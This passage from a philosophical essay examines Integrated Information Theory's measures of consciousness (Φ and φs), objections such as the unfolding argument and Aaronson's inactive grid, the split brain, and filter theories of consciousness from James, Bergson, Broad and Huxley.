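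If IIT is correct, the quality of experience can vary while the amount of consciousness stays fixed, but any change in the amount also changes the quality. Lee's account of subjectivity also implies that the amount can't change without the quality changing, but for a different reason.

Albantakis and colleagues include the values of distinctions and relations in the structure, and they hold that every property of an experience corresponds to a property of its structure. Making every unit in the ring slightly noisier would weaken all the values and leave the pattern of distinctions and relations unchanged. On their account, the noisier ring must have a different experience as well as a smaller amount of consciousness, though they do not explain what the difference would feel like. The quality would stay the same only if it were defined as the pattern without the values.

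The arithmetic alone does not guarantee that any real complexes have equal totals and different structures. Tononi's 2004 paper describes two networks of four units that both have a Φ of 10 bits but different tables of exchanges. In one, the first unit sends signals to the other three. In the other, the units form a chain. But signals in these networks travel only one way, so neither would be a complex on the current definition.

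Rings provide an example that works under the current definition. A ring of seven units in the states ON, ON, OFF, OFF, ON, ON, OFF has seven distinctions, each with a value of 1. Units 6 and 1 are the only pair that specify the same state for the unit between them, so there is only one relation.

| | φs | Distinctions | Relations | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Five units, all ON** | 2 | 5, worth 1 each | 5, worth 0.5 each | 7.5 |
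| **Seven units, mixed states** | 2 | 7, worth 1 each | 1, worth 0.5 | 7.5 |

The two rings have exactly the same Φ, but the smaller one has nearly all the relations. The difference is a little like seeing a scene rather than a collection of separate objects, though the comparison doesn't imply that a ring of seven units sees anything. The difference also lasts, because the units in the larger ring copy each other and so move the same pattern of states around the ring.

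If IIT is correct, this is enough for the weak claim. It gives less support to the strong claim, which requires the amounts to match across everything the two systems experience. If all seven units were ON, the larger ring would have a Φ of 10.5, which the smaller ring can never reach. The larger ring also has more distinctions, so the two may differ in what they experience as well as how they experience it.

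### How much architecture changes Φ

Rings are unusual in having so little structure. Albantakis and colleagues compared several networks of six units, all in the same state. In one, which they call a specialised lattice, the units have different roles and overlapping connections. It had 27 distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452, compared with a Φ of 7.65 for the ring of six. A third network, made of three weakly connected pairs, split into three separate complexes.

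The differences can be even larger in bigger systems. A complex of n units can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions, and any set of distinctions can in principle be related. Six units could therefore have up to 63 distinctions and about nine billion billion relations. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) show in *Upper bounds for integrated information* that the total value of the relations can also grow faster than exponentially as units are added. They expect Φ to be enormous for parts of the human cortex and very low for the cerebellum, which has more neurons but breaks up into many small complexes.

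Two large architectures are therefore very unlikely to have the same Φ by chance. An engineer might be able to make them match by gradually strengthening the connections in the one with the lower value. But a small change can move the boundary of a complex and make Φ jump, so it might skip the value she wants. When Albantakis and colleagues slightly modified the lattice, four of its units together had a φs of 0.27, while all six together had only 0.15. The complex therefore shrank from six units to four, and every distinction that depended on the other two disappeared.

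### Three networks that count coins

Albantakis and colleagues also describe three networks that do the same job with different architectures. The job could be operating a tollbooth that opens its gate after eight coins. Each network has three units, which together have eight possible states. Every coin moves the network to its next state, and the eighth also opens the gate and returns the network to its starting state. The networks behave the same way and their overall states follow the same order, but their units affect each other differently. The researchers analysed each network just after the first coin.

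| | φs | Φ | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First network** | 2 | 21.01 | One complex with six distinctions and many relations |
| **Second network** | 2 | 3.64 | One complex with fewer distinctions, all different from the first network's, and fewer relations |
| **Third network** | 0 | Low for each part | Three small complexes, because one unit affects the other two and receives nothing back |

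Whether the first two networks are equally conscious depends on which number measures the amount of consciousness. If it is φs, they are equally conscious but their experiences have nothing in common, which is the kind of case the strong claim describes. If it is Φ, the first network is almost six times as conscious as the second.

Albantakis and colleagues choose Φ, but one could argue for φs because it determines whether a set of units has any experience at all. That makes it closer to what Lee compares to the light in a room. Φ adds up everything in the experience, so it faces the same objections as richness. A defender of Φ could answer that φs reflects only a system's weakest point and ignores almost everything else about it. For example, φs is 2 ibits for both a ring of five reliable units and a ring of seven.

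Even researchers sympathetic to IIT doubt that Φ is the right measure. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, point out that a large enough grid of inactive logic gates would have an arbitrarily high Φ, although according to IIT it would experience only an unchanging empty space. They argue that it is unclear which aspect of experience Φ captures, and suggest replacing it with several quantities, which could include the average of Φ over time, how much the structure changes, and how complex it is. But if two minds had to match on every quantity to be equally conscious, including the structure's complexity, many differences in the quality of their experience would mean that they were not equally conscious.

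### The unfolding argument

The third coin counter behaves just like the first, but as a whole it has no experience. Critics of IIT have turned cases like this into a general objection. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) explains the best-known version, which Doerig and colleagues call the unfolding argument.

Suppose a network with feedback runs for ten steps. An engineer could build ten copies of its units, one for each step, and connect each copy only to the next, so that signals travel only forwards. This unfolded network gives the same output as the original for every input. According to IIT, the original might be highly conscious, while the unfolded network has a φs of zero and no experience as a whole.

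If a woman in an experiment says that she sees a red square, her unfolded counterpart would press the same buttons and say the same words. Researchers learn about people's experiences mainly from what they say and do, so an experiment on the counterpart would produce the same data. If the data support the conclusion that the woman is conscious, they seem to support it equally for her counterpart, and IIT is wrong. If the data do not support that conclusion for the woman, it is hard to see how any experiment could confirm that feedback matters.

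Supporters of IIT accept that a system can behave like a conscious one without being conscious. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that consciousness depends on what a system is, and that its behaviour can't settle whether it is conscious. Albantakis and colleagues would test the theory on human brains first, then apply it to other systems if it succeeds. People know from their own case that they are conscious, and everyone who has taken part in an experiment so far has had a brain with many feedback connections. It is therefore reasonable to trust their reports without trusting those of a machine built to reproduce them.

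This defence of using human evidence is fair but does not fully answer the objection. Evidence from ordinary brains cannot distinguish IIT from a rival theory that makes the same predictions about every ordinary brain but also counts unfolded networks as conscious. Supporters would have to prefer IIT for other reasons, such as how simply it explains the properties of experience.

Recurrent processing theory, which holds that processing is conscious only if it involves feedback, may share this problem with IIT. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that the theory can also be understood as one about physical causes. On that reading, it too would treat a network and its unfolded version differently.

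The argument also means that we cannot ask two systems with different architectures about their experience to find out whether they are equally conscious. If IIT is correct, their reports could be identical even if their experience differed in quality, amount or both.

### Why IIT implies that computers are not conscious

A laptop could also simulate the first coin counter. The program would track three units that affect one another, but the laptop would not contain three parts with those effects, because its memory and processor are physically connected in a very different way. *From cacophony to hierarchy* explains this as a difference between levels of description. An algorithm is more abstract than the machine that runs it, and in IIT consciousness depends on the physical machine.

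According to *What we are is more than what we do*, a computer would probably break up into many parts with hardly any causal structure, whatever software it ran. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi draw the same conclusion and say that each part would have a trivial Φ. A perfect simulation of a human brain would therefore lack the brain's experience. Switching from a program that simulates a unified view of a room to one that simulates a fragmented view would not replace one human-like experience with another, because neither program would produce one.

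According to the theory, a silicon brain would be conscious in the way people are if its physical parts affected one another as neurons do.

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) mainly argues against Tononi and Koch's claim that a digitally simulated brain would have no consciousness. One reason to doubt the claim comes from Chalmers's thought experiment about the man at the basketball game, whose neurons an engineer replaces one at a time with chips. IIT's implications for him depend on how the chips work inside. Albantakis and colleagues require each unit of a complex to be more integrated than any system made from the parts inside it. A chip that worked as a single integrated unit might therefore take a neuron's place, but one built like an ordinary processor might not, because it would break up into smaller pieces.

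With enough chips of the second kind, the man would lose his experience of the game without behaving any differently. Chalmers found a sudden loss very implausible because no known fundamental law contains such a jump. IIT would be a law with such a jump, since a slight change can remove units from a complex. This makes the theory consistent, but anyone who shares Chalmers's intuition could reasonably count the result against it.

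### Whether Φ is defined for real brains

These calculations all use imaginary networks with a few units. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that a full calculation for a realistic system is not feasible, because the number of possible complexes, cuts and distinctions grows too quickly. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi compare this difficulty to problems in statistical physics and quantum mechanics that physicists solve approximately.

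Barrett and colleagues argue that the difficulty is more basic, because for real physical systems, including brains, Φ has no defined value to approximate. The formulas need the probability of each next state given only the present state. This works if the description of the present state includes everything relevant to what happens next, but many descriptions don't. For example, someone who knows only that a lift is at the third floor can't say how likely it is to reach the fourth floor next, because that depends on whether it was going up or down when it arrived.

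IIT requires comparing every way of dividing a brain into units and moments, because the complex is whichever set has the highest φs under any of these divisions. Barrett and colleagues argue that some divisions will resemble the description of the lift, and the formulas give no result for them. One possible solution is to treat all histories as equally likely, but the result does not always settle on a value as the calculation includes longer histories.

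Continuous quantities, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane, raise related problems. IIT's formulas assume that all possible states are equally likely to begin with, which makes no sense for a quantity with no fixed limits. The most successful theories in physics also describe the world using continuous fields, whereas IIT needs separate units that change in discrete steps.

Albantakis and colleagues outline a way to search for the right units, starting with the smallest and combining them into larger ones. If the smallest units had no hidden memory, their behaviour might determine the probabilities for everything built from them. But Barrett and colleagues say no one has investigated how to search through all the possible units of a real system, and the search could not begin until someone had solved the problem of memory.

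They also object to calling existing brain measurements approximations of Φ. Newton's theory of gravity gives an approximate path for a rocket, because physicists can calculate how far that path might differ from the one given by Einstein's theory. A country's economic output is only a proxy for its standard of living, since no formula connects the two. The perturbational complexity index (PCI), which measures the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse, is also a proxy. Two people with the same PCI need not have the same Φ, even if someone eventually defines Φ for brains.

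The one-way dependence of amount on quality does not rely on solving these problems, and would hold in any repaired version of IIT that still calculated the amount from the structure. But IIT cannot currently be used to tell whether two real brains are equally conscious or one is more conscious than the other, because neither brain has a Φ to compare. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the only solution may be to calculate everything from a system's arrangement at a single moment, without referring to its past or future states. That would be a major change to a theory that identifies experience with causes and effects, and it could change which systems count as equally conscious.

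## How patterns of connection shape experience

IIT makes claims about the quality of experience that do not depend on Φ, which nobody can calculate for a brain. Barrett and colleagues point out that, in simple networks, researchers can work out which distinctions exist and how they overlap without calculating Φ. Supporters of the theory have used this to argue that different patterns of connection produce different kinds of experience. In *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) compare the project with chemistry, which explains many compounds with a small set of elements and bonds. They propose that grids of units produce the experience of space, one-way chains produce the flow of time, and branching trees produce objects.

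### A grid and a chain

Someone looking at the night sky can pick out regions of any size, from a single star to the whole sky. Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, call these regions spots and argue that the sky feels spread out because of how these spots overlap. Larger spots contain smaller ones. When two spots partly overlap, their shared region and their combined region are also spots. According to Grasso and colleagues, neighbouring spots would feel unrelated without the shared regions, and space would feel fragmented without the combined ones.

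*Why does time feel the way it does?* (Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi, 2024) gives a parallel account of hearing the first four notes of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. When the fourth note sounds, the listener still experiences the other three, but as just past. Her experience includes moments of different lengths, which contain and overlap one another much as spots do. But each moment also seems to slip away, from now towards a moment ago.

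Suppose seven units, A to G, stand in a row. In an undirected grid, each unit affects itself most strongly and its two neighbours equally. In a directed chain, each unit mainly affects the neighbour on its left. Barrett and colleagues use a simple rule in which a set of units contributes a distinction if it is an unbroken run, because dividing a run always cuts a connection, but not if it has a gap. By this rule, the grid and the chain have the same 28 distinctions: seven single units, six pairs, five runs of three, and so on up to the whole row.

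The full calculations are messier. Comolatti and colleagues found 79 distinctions among the 127 possible sets in a seven-unit chain, and Haun and Tononi found 133 among the 255 possible sets in an eight-unit grid, so some sets with gaps count too. But the unbroken runs show most clearly how the two systems differ. Here are two overlapping runs of four units, with the causes and effects they would typically have:

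| | Undirected grid | Directed chain |
|---|---|---|
| **BCDE** | Cause BCDE, effect BCDE | Cause CDE, effect BCD |
| **CDEF** | Cause CDEF, effect CDEF | Cause DEF, effect CDE |
| **Overlap between the effect of CDEF and the cause of BCDE** | CDE | CDE, which is all of both |
| **Overlap between the effect of BCDE and the cause of CDEF** | CDE | Only D |

In the grid, each run has its cause and effect in the same place. Haun and Tononi found this for 115 of their 133 distinctions, and nearly all the others were off by one unit. So the two runs overlap in the same way whichever one we start from. Nothing puts one before the other, so IIT implies that they feel like neighbouring regions. In the chain, causes lie towards the right and effects towards the left. The effect of CDEF covers the same units as the cause of BCDE, but the cause of CDEF shares only one unit with the effect of BCDE. This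 gives the two runs an order, and IIT implies that CDEF feels like the later moment.

Comolatti and colleagues consider a state in which only D and G are ON. In their directed chain, this state corresponds to two notes, one sounding now and one a moment ago. In an undirected grid, it should correspond to two marks some distance apart in an otherwise empty space. Felt flow is one of the clearest candidates for a difference in how experience is given, and here it depends entirely on the direction of the connections.

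Comolatti and colleagues suppose that each state of the chain lasts about 30 milliseconds, and that a delay in its input lets seven units hold a trace of about 210 milliseconds of sound. The listener's sense of succession belongs to a single brief state and does not depend on anything moving. The next state brings another, slightly different experience.

This account explains the order of moments better than their apparent flow. Musical pitches also have an order, from low to high, but a chord does not seem to slip away from its top note to its bottom one. Comolatti and colleagues could answer that the brain does not represent pitch with the same kind of one-way overlap. But they hold that such overlap is sufficient for the feeling of flow, and a match between two structures does not establish that. The account will be much more convincing to someone who already accepts that an experience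 is identical to a structure.

Haun and Tononi showed that space requires more than a large number of distinctions. They randomly rewired their grid, keeping the number of units and connections the same. The random network had 153 distinctions, but none of them overlapped in all the ways that space requires, while 117 of the grid's 133 did.

### Objects and colours

Someone who cannot read sees the letter S as a curved mark. Once she has learned the letter, she sees the mark as an S, one of many shapes the letter can take. Grasso and colleagues think this experience combines a configuration, which binds certain curves into this particular mark, with a concept, which binds the mark to all the other marks that would count as an S.

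They suggest that a branching tree of units could specify both. Some units would respond only when several features occur together, and units further along would respond to any one of several such combinations. The ventral visual stream, a pathway that helps people recognise what they see, is organised roughly this way and contains cells that respond selectively to faces. If the account is right, damage to the higher levels should impair the experience of an object as such while sparing the experience of its features. The account is unfinished and mostly concerns what people experience rather than how they experience it. People can also be mistaken about what they see, as when they see a badly written 5 as an S.

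Colour is harder to analyse because introspection reveals almost nothing about its structure. Nobody can divide the redness of red into parts. Grasso and colleagues conjecture that small, tightly interconnected groups of neurons specify each colour. They hope to study those groups first and infer the structure of the experience from them. This inference works only if all quality is structure, so it could not persuade anyone who thinks colours are an exception.

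### Comparing the amounts

Nobody appears to have compared Φ for an undirected grid and a directed chain of the same size. Haun and Tononi left Φ out because they were studying quality, and Comolatti and colleagues do not report it either. Comparing the two papers' counts of distinctions would not help, because their networks differ in size, connection strength and the rule each unit follows.

The closest comparison is between the six-unit ring and the specialised lattice, which had a far higher Φ. But unlike a plain grid, the lattice has units with different roles, and unlike the chain, the ring has no distinctions larger than a single unit. The figure for the lattice is also less settled than it looks, because Albantakis and colleagues reported 6,747 in a preprint instead of 11,452.

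An older result suggests that the direction of connections can strongly affect Φ. Jois and Nagaraj (2017), in *Simulation Study of Two Measures of Integrated Information*, applied the earliest definition of Φ to networks of eight units. A one-way path scored 10.1, a one-way ring 20.3 and a two-way ring 40.5. On the current definition, the one-way path would not be conscious as a whole. These figures therefore do not estimate Φ as it is now defined, but they are a reason not to assume that a grid and a chain would have the same Φ. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi show that regular wiring allows much higher totals than random wiring, but grids and chains are both regular, so this does not settle whether they would match.

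Attention offers a case where the amounts would certainly be equal. Haun and Tononi simulated attention by making four neighbouring units in their grid slightly more responsive. This strengthened many of the relations in that part of the structure, which they think makes an attended region stand out, and the experience remained spatial. Suppose an engineer makes the three units at one end of the row more responsive, then does the same at the other end instead. The two versions are mirror images, so they have exactly the same Φ.

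However, the two versions also have exactly the same structure. "Left" and "right" are labels we give the ends of the row from outside, so according to IIT the two versions would feel exactly alike. A perfect colour swap raises the same difficulty for structuralists. In a whole brain, other connections could make the two ends different, and attending to the left would then feel different from attending to the right. But the two states would no longer be perfect mirror images, so their Φ might differ.

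### Changing connections but not activity

IIT's most distinctive prediction about quality is that changing the connections in a grid should change experience, even when activity and behaviour stay comparable. Grasso and colleagues say that failing to find this change would count against the theory. Many neuroscientists would instead expect the experience of a star on the left to depend on which neurons are active and what they cause the person to do. *Of maps and grids* describes simple networks that register where a stimulus is and turn the eyes towards it. The networks' activity fully explains how they do this, but the paper argues that we also need their causal powers to explain why the stimulus appears at a place in an extended space. Haun and Tononi add that an observer can read a star's position from a camera's sensor, but that this gives us no reason to think the camera experiences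 space.

They also describe an experiment that tried to change connections in people. Participants repeatedly saw two points flash simultaneously at positions whose neurons in the visual cortex have direct sideways connections. Neurons that are active together tend to strengthen their connections, so the training should have strengthened the connections between these neurons. Afterwards, points at untrained positions further apart looked closer together than before. This fits the prediction that stronger connections contract experienced space, and it is harder to explain as a learned response to the trained points themselves. But the researchers inferred from the training that the connections were stronger. The training might also have changed how neurons responded to the later points, in which case that change in activity would explain the result.

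Keeping behaviour comparable raises a further difficulty. Researchers knew that the participants' experience had changed because their judgements of distance had changed. No experiment could have detected the change if everything the participants said and did had stayed the same. The prediction is therefore testable only if "comparable" behaviour can include different reports, which require different activity somewhere in the brain. So the activity to hold fixed is that of the grid itself while the person is looking. A version of the prediction that held all behaviour fixed would face the same problem as the unfolded network, whose reports match the original's exactly.

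Blind spots provide another test. Damage to part of the visual cortex can leave a scotoma, an area of the visual field in which a person sees nothing. Haun and Tononi note that this area is missing from the patient's experience, rather than looking dark or empty. The space that patients can imagine also shrinks after surgeons remove the visual cortex on one side. If connections create experienced space, damage to the cortex should also warp the space around the gap, as though someone had cut a hole in a cloth and sewn the edges together. A temporary blind spot that leaves the cortex intact should not have this effect.

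IIT distinguishes an inactive neuron from an inactivated one. An inactive neuron is silent but could fire, so its silence still makes a difference to other neurons, whereas an inactivated neuron cannot fire. In their preprint, Albantakis and colleagues describe a five-unit network with a Φ of 10.79. Turning one unit OFF changed many distinctions and slightly raised Φ. Fixing the same unit permanently OFF removed it from the complex and reduced Φ to 3.31.

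INTREPID, a collaboration between supporters of IIT and supporters of predictive processing, which explains experience by the brain's predictions about its sensory input, is testing these ideas. Grasso and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the prediction about warped space was still under test, and they cited no result. They also cite an INTREPID study that uses light to control chosen neurons to test whether silent neurons contribute to perceived space. According to IIT, making silent neurons unable to fire should alter that space, but leaving them silent and able to fire should not. Grasso and colleagues state the reverse, apparently by mistake, since the reverse would contradict the theory's account of inactive units.

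The predictions about time are further from being tested. Comolatti and colleagues expect that a chain with more units would mean a longer experienced present, and that stimulating one end of the chain would make a sound seem to happen now, while stimulating the other would make it seem to have happened earlier. They also expect changes in connection strength to make time seem to pass faster or slower. But nobody knows whether the brain contains such chains or where they would be, though Comolatti and colleagues suggest looking in the auditory cortex.

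### The grid that does nothing

If silent units contribute to experience, a large enough grid could have an enormous Φ while doing nothing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised this kind of objection in a 2014 blog post, *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, after being challenged to support his doubts about IIT with a calculation. His example was a circuit that corrects errors in data. He later wrote in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that the theory seems to imply that a large enough version of this simple circuit would be vastly more conscious than a person. Discussion has since centred on a simpler example, a flat grid of logic gates that are all inactive.

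In his reply, "Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider", Tononi accepted that the grid would be conscious. Even a blank wall looks extended, and according to IIT this requires an immense number of spots and relations, so an experience of empty space contains far more than it seems to.

Aaronson also complained of a double standard. Tononi counts it as a success that IIT assigns the cerebellum a low Φ, because the cerebellum seems not to be conscious. But Aaronson recalls in a later post that when he said a grid seems not to be conscious, Tononi told him not to rely on intuition. The cases differ somewhat, because people with severe damage to the cerebellum can still describe their experience, which is evidence that it contributes little. There is no comparable evidence about grids, but that also leaves Tononi without independent support for saying that a grid is conscious.

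A recent proof makes the objection harder to avoid. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, studies a ring of N units in which each unit looks at itself and the next two units clockwise. It turns ON if an odd number of those three are ON, and otherwise turns OFF. If every unit is ON, they all stay ON for ever. Using Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, Mayeux shows that the whole ring is a complex whenever N is at least 8 and is not a multiple of 3. With every unit ON, its Φ is at least

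2^⌊N²/8⌋ × 2⁻ᴺ / (2N) − 1

where the half brackets mean rounding down. For 20 units, this is 2⁵⁰ × 2⁻²⁰ / 40 − 1, or about 27 million. For 40 units it is about 1.8 × 10⁴⁶. The units are active rather than silent, but nothing in the ring ever changes, and each unit reads only three others however large the ring becomes. Critics no longer have to guess how Φ would grow in a simple system on the current definition.

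The philosopher Adam Pautz (2015) observes in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?* that if a grid had ten times the Φ of your brain, then according to the theory it would have ten times the "amount" of consciousness. It is hard to say what the grid would have ten times as much of. It would not be ten times as awake, and an experience of empty space does not feel ten times as strong as a toothache.

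Barrett and colleagues reply that a high Φ is not simply more consciousness. The three measures they suggest in its place give the grid very different scores:

| | What it would capture | The inactive grid |
|---|---|---|
| **Average Φ over time** | How intense consciousness is | Very high |
| **Variation in the Φ-structure over time** | How much the contents change | Zero |
| **Complexity of the Φ-structure** | How complex the experience is | Minimal |

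On this view, the grid's experience of empty space is minimal, however large the grid is. Barrett and colleagues admit this is still counterintuitive, but they consider it a much smaller problem than an inactive grid having unlimited consciousness.

The measure of complexity helps most in answering the objection. The measure of variation fits less well with the rest of the theory. In IIT, each experience belongs to a single brief state, and a person who stares at a blank wall for a second is no less conscious just because nothing changes during that second. Barrett and colleagues say that an inactive grid would have one experience when someone assembled it and no more while it stayed inactive. Comolatti and colleagues suggest instead that a system has a new experience at each step, even if that experience is identical to the last. In that case, the grid would keep experiencing empty space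 for as long as it worked.

The reply may also work only for the simplest systems. An engineer could connect a huge number of gates irregularly and keep them switching on and off in varied but purposeless patterns. If the result were still a single complex, it might score highly on all three measures, but it would seem no more conscious than the grid did. And if average Φ measures intensity, even the inactive grid has an extremely intense experience of nothing in particular.

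The reply creates a larger problem for IIT, because it means giving up the idea that Φ measures the amount of consciousness as a single number. Barrett and colleagues also doubt that measures based on the Φ-structure could cover everything that matters about a conscious state, such as a sense of self or the capacity to suffer. IIT's accounts of space and time could still hold, since they never used Φ. But IIT would no longer provide a way to tell when two different minds are equally conscious, because comparing them would raise the same weighting problem as comparing the crow with the person.

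### The split brain

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the cerebral cortex. In experiments that Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began in the 1960s, patients who had had this operation stared at a point on a screen while a picture of, say, a spoon flashed to the left of it. Signals from that side reach the right hemisphere, and the left hemisphere usually controls speech. A patient would often say that he had seen nothing, but his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, could pick out a spoon by touch.

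The obvious explanation is that the operation creates two streams of experience, only one of which can talk. But most patients behave like one person in everyday life, and some laboratory evidence also suggests a single stream. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could indicate, aloud or with either hand, where something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, but could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. They concluded that the operation had divided perception but not consciousness. However, the hemispheres may still share some information through deeper parts of the brain, or one may pick up cues from movements the other makes, and two streams coordinated in these ways would be hard to distinguish from one stream with divided perception.

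Grasso and colleagues list the split brain among the cases in which the cortex can divide into more than one complex. On IIT, each fibre the surgeon cuts weakens the connection between the hemispheres, so the φs of the whole falls. Once it drops below the φs of a hemisphere on its own, the single complex breaks up. IIT does not allow one mind to become two by degrees, as Bostrom's leaky insulation example suggested it might, so cutting one more fibre could turn one experience into two.

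Whether the patient would then have more or less consciousness depends on the measure. The number of experiences would double, because there would be two streams instead of one. Total Φ would probably collapse, because every relation between the hemispheres would disappear. For example, splitting a six-unit complex in half would lower the maximum number of relations from billions of billions to 127 in each half. These are limits for tiny networks, not estimates for brains, but they show how much of Φ can depend on keeping a system whole. The patient would still be as wakeful as before, and there is no obvious reason his toothache would hurt less.

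If Pinto and colleagues are right, the operation leaves one mind whose experience is arranged differently. The patient would still see both sides of the room but would no longer experience many of the relations between them. This would be closer than most real cases to what the strong claim describes, because a lasting change in architecture would have made his experience less unified without making him less awake. But he would also have lost some of what he used to experience, so the amount of consciousness, measured by richness, would have fallen.

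## Filtering: does it reduce consciousness or reshape it?

A difference in filtering is less drastic than cutting the fibres between the hemispheres, but two minds with permanently different filters could still differ in everything they experienced. Some filters keep everything and only rearrange it. Others let less through, which suggests that a mind with a stricter filter of this kind would be less conscious.

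The psychologist and philosopher William James, in *Human Immortality* (1898), compared the brain to filters of both kinds. Coloured glass limits the colours of the light that passes through it, while a prism or a lens gives the light a new path or shape. James used these comparisons to make the same point, but they have different implications for the amount of light. Suppose a white beam carries 100 units of energy, 30 of them in the red part. Red glass absorbs everything else, so only 30 units come out. An ideal prism spreads the beam into a band of colours, and an ideal lens concentrates it on a point, but all 100 units come out of either one. (Real prisms and lenses lose a little.)

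Suppose an observer sees the prism's band of colours through a slit that shows only the red end. She receives 30 units, the same as she would behind the red glass. So a filter that redirects light preserves the total but can still leave less in any one place.

### Brains that transmit consciousness

James was answering an objection to life after death: thought depends on the brain, so it seems that thought must stop when the brain dies. He replied that one thing can depend on another without being its product. A kettle produces steam, but an organ's keys only control which pipes release air that comes from elsewhere. He suggested that consciousness may already exist outside the brain, which lets some of it through in a particular form. In *Mind-Energy*, the French philosopher Henri Bergson makes a similar point about a coat on a nail, which falls if someone pulls out the nail even though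 the nail did not make it. Paul Marshall, in *The brain doesn't create consciousness*, a recent defence of this view, adds that a tap controls the flow of water without making any.

In *Matter and Memory* (1896), Bergson argues that every material object acts on every other and passes on all the influence it receives. A living being can choose how to respond, so it lets most of these influences pass through it and holds back those that matter to its possible actions. The influences it holds back are what it consciously perceives. Perceiving a tree therefore leaves out most of the tree and adds nothing to it. Bergson compared this holding back to the reflection of light that strikes the boundary between two materials at too shallow an angle to pass through.

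Such a reflection keeps all the light, but the light stands for the influence of matter, so the comparison doesn't imply that the filter only redirects consciousness. Bergson says that objects which merely act on one another neither perceive nor are perceived consciously. On his account, selection explains how conscious perception arises in the first place, rather than limiting a supply that already exists.

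The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1949), in *The Relevance of Psychical Research to Philosophy*, recommended taking Bergson's theory more seriously. In Broad's version, each person could remember everything that has ever happened to them and perceive everything happening anywhere in the universe, but the brain and senses shut out nearly all of this and leave only the small part likely to be useful.

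Broad's main reason was that he thought experiments had established telepathy and precognition. In one series by Samuel Soal, a man wrote down the initial of one of five animals each time someone in another room turned over a card. His answers matched the *next* card so often that Broad put the odds against chance at about 10³⁵ to 1. In 1978 Betty Markwick showed that Soal had manipulated his data.

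The novelist Aldous Huxley (1954) made the theory famous in *The Doors of Perception*, written after he took mescaline in May 1953. He called the brain a "reducing valve" that turns "Mind at Large" into a "measly trickle" of consciousness. He thought drugs, hypnosis and spiritual exercises could open a way around the valve, letting through something more than ordinary experience and "above all something different". When Huxley quoted Broad, he left out the word "potentially", making it sound as if everyone already has the powers Broad described, though he restored the word a few lines later.

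The valve fits only part of what Huxley described. The books in his study glowed with brighter colours, as if more were getting through. But he also lost nearly all interest in where things were, what time it was and doing anything. He could still judge distances as he walked around the room, so he still perceived space, but it mattered less to him than the colour and significance of things. This suggests that the drug rearranged his experience as well as intensifying it.

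Idealists go further than James and hold that consciousness, or something like it, is the basis of everything. In Bernardo Kastrup's analytic idealism, matter is how a universal consciousness appears from outside, and individual subjects are like whirlpools in an ocean. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) adapt this picture in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*. They hold that a subject must be a living body that actively maintains itself, and conclude that artificial intelligence is not conscious.

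### Whether the total is fixed

These theories suggest an argument for the strong claim:

1. Brains do not create or destroy consciousness. They only transmit it.
2. They transmit it as a prism transmits light, changing its form but not its amount.
3. So the total amount of consciousness is fixed, whatever brains there are.
4. So brains differ only in how consciousness appears in them, and nobody is more conscious than anyone else.

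James allowed that something like the first step might be true, but he explicitly rejected the third. He wrote that no law like the conservation of energy seems to govern the amount of consciousness. When one person wakes up, nobody else has to fall asleep to keep the total constant. He saw no limit to how much consciousness could increase, and cited the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, who had proposed a law of the increase of spiritual energy.

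James said this because some of his listeners doubted immortality on the grounds that heaven would have to hold so many people, and he wanted to persuade them that there was room for everyone. But his picture of the brain also conflicts with the second step. He imagined the material world as a mostly opaque dome, with brains as the places where light gets through. The rays vary "in quantity and quality" as the dome becomes more or less opaque. More light gets through when the brain is fully active, and very little during heavy sleep. So the same change in the brain affects both the amount of consciousness and its quality.

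Bergson did not hold that the total amount of consciousness is fixed either. In *Matter and Memory* he proposed a strict law linking how much a living being consciously perceives to how freely it can act. A simple organism that reacts as soon as something touches it perceives very little, while an animal that can see danger far off and decide what to do perceives much more. In *Mind-Energy* he described the mind as a force that can "draw from itself more than it contains", which a conservation law would rule out.

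Broad wrote about what a person could perceive or remember, which concerns the possible contents of consciousness rather than its quantity. Huxley's valve lets through more at some times than at others. Bekkers and Ciaunica use the idealists' ocean to explain how a subject relates to the rest of nature, not to measure anything, though the image may suggest a fixed quantity of water.

Bekkers and Ciaunica also use "consciousness" in an unusual way, to mean a basic process of living that continues in dreamless sleep. They distinguish this process from what it is like to be someone, which is less basic and vanishes under anaesthesia. Even if the total amount of the process never changed, a patient under anaesthesia would have no phenomenal consciousness.

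So the argument for a fixed total combines James's claim that consciousness exists before the brain with a conservation law that he rejected. Someone could still defend the argument, but they would have to explain why consciousness should be conserved, as energy is.

### What a fixed total would leave open

Even with such a law, the fourth step would not follow from the third. If the universe contained a fixed total of 1,000 units of consciousness, one person could still have two of them and another could have five. The strong claim compares individual minds, so its defender would need to show that brains with different filters receive equal shares. The prism image gives no reason to think they do, as the observer at the slit illustrates.

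The first step is also hard to support with evidence. James argued that science can establish only that consciousness changes when the brain changes, and that nobody can explain how a brain would produce or transmit consciousness. He concluded that the production and transmission theories are "exactly on a par". Closer to Truth's *James's Plural Consciousness, Brain as Filter of a Wider Consciousness* describes the standard reply that if the evidence fits both theories equally well, we should prefer production because it is simpler and does not require an additional source of consciousness outside the brain.

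Production and transmission can both explain why damage to the visual cortex makes someone blind. The brain may no longer be able to produce visual experience, or it may no longer be able to let that experience through. James quotes the philosopher F. C. S. Schiller, who thought that recovery from brain injury favoured transmission. Patients sometimes regain an ability when other parts of the brain take over from the injured part, and Schiller found it easiest to suppose that consciousness had turned those parts into a new mechanism. But it's at least as easy to suppose that the remaining neurons learned to do what the injured part had done.

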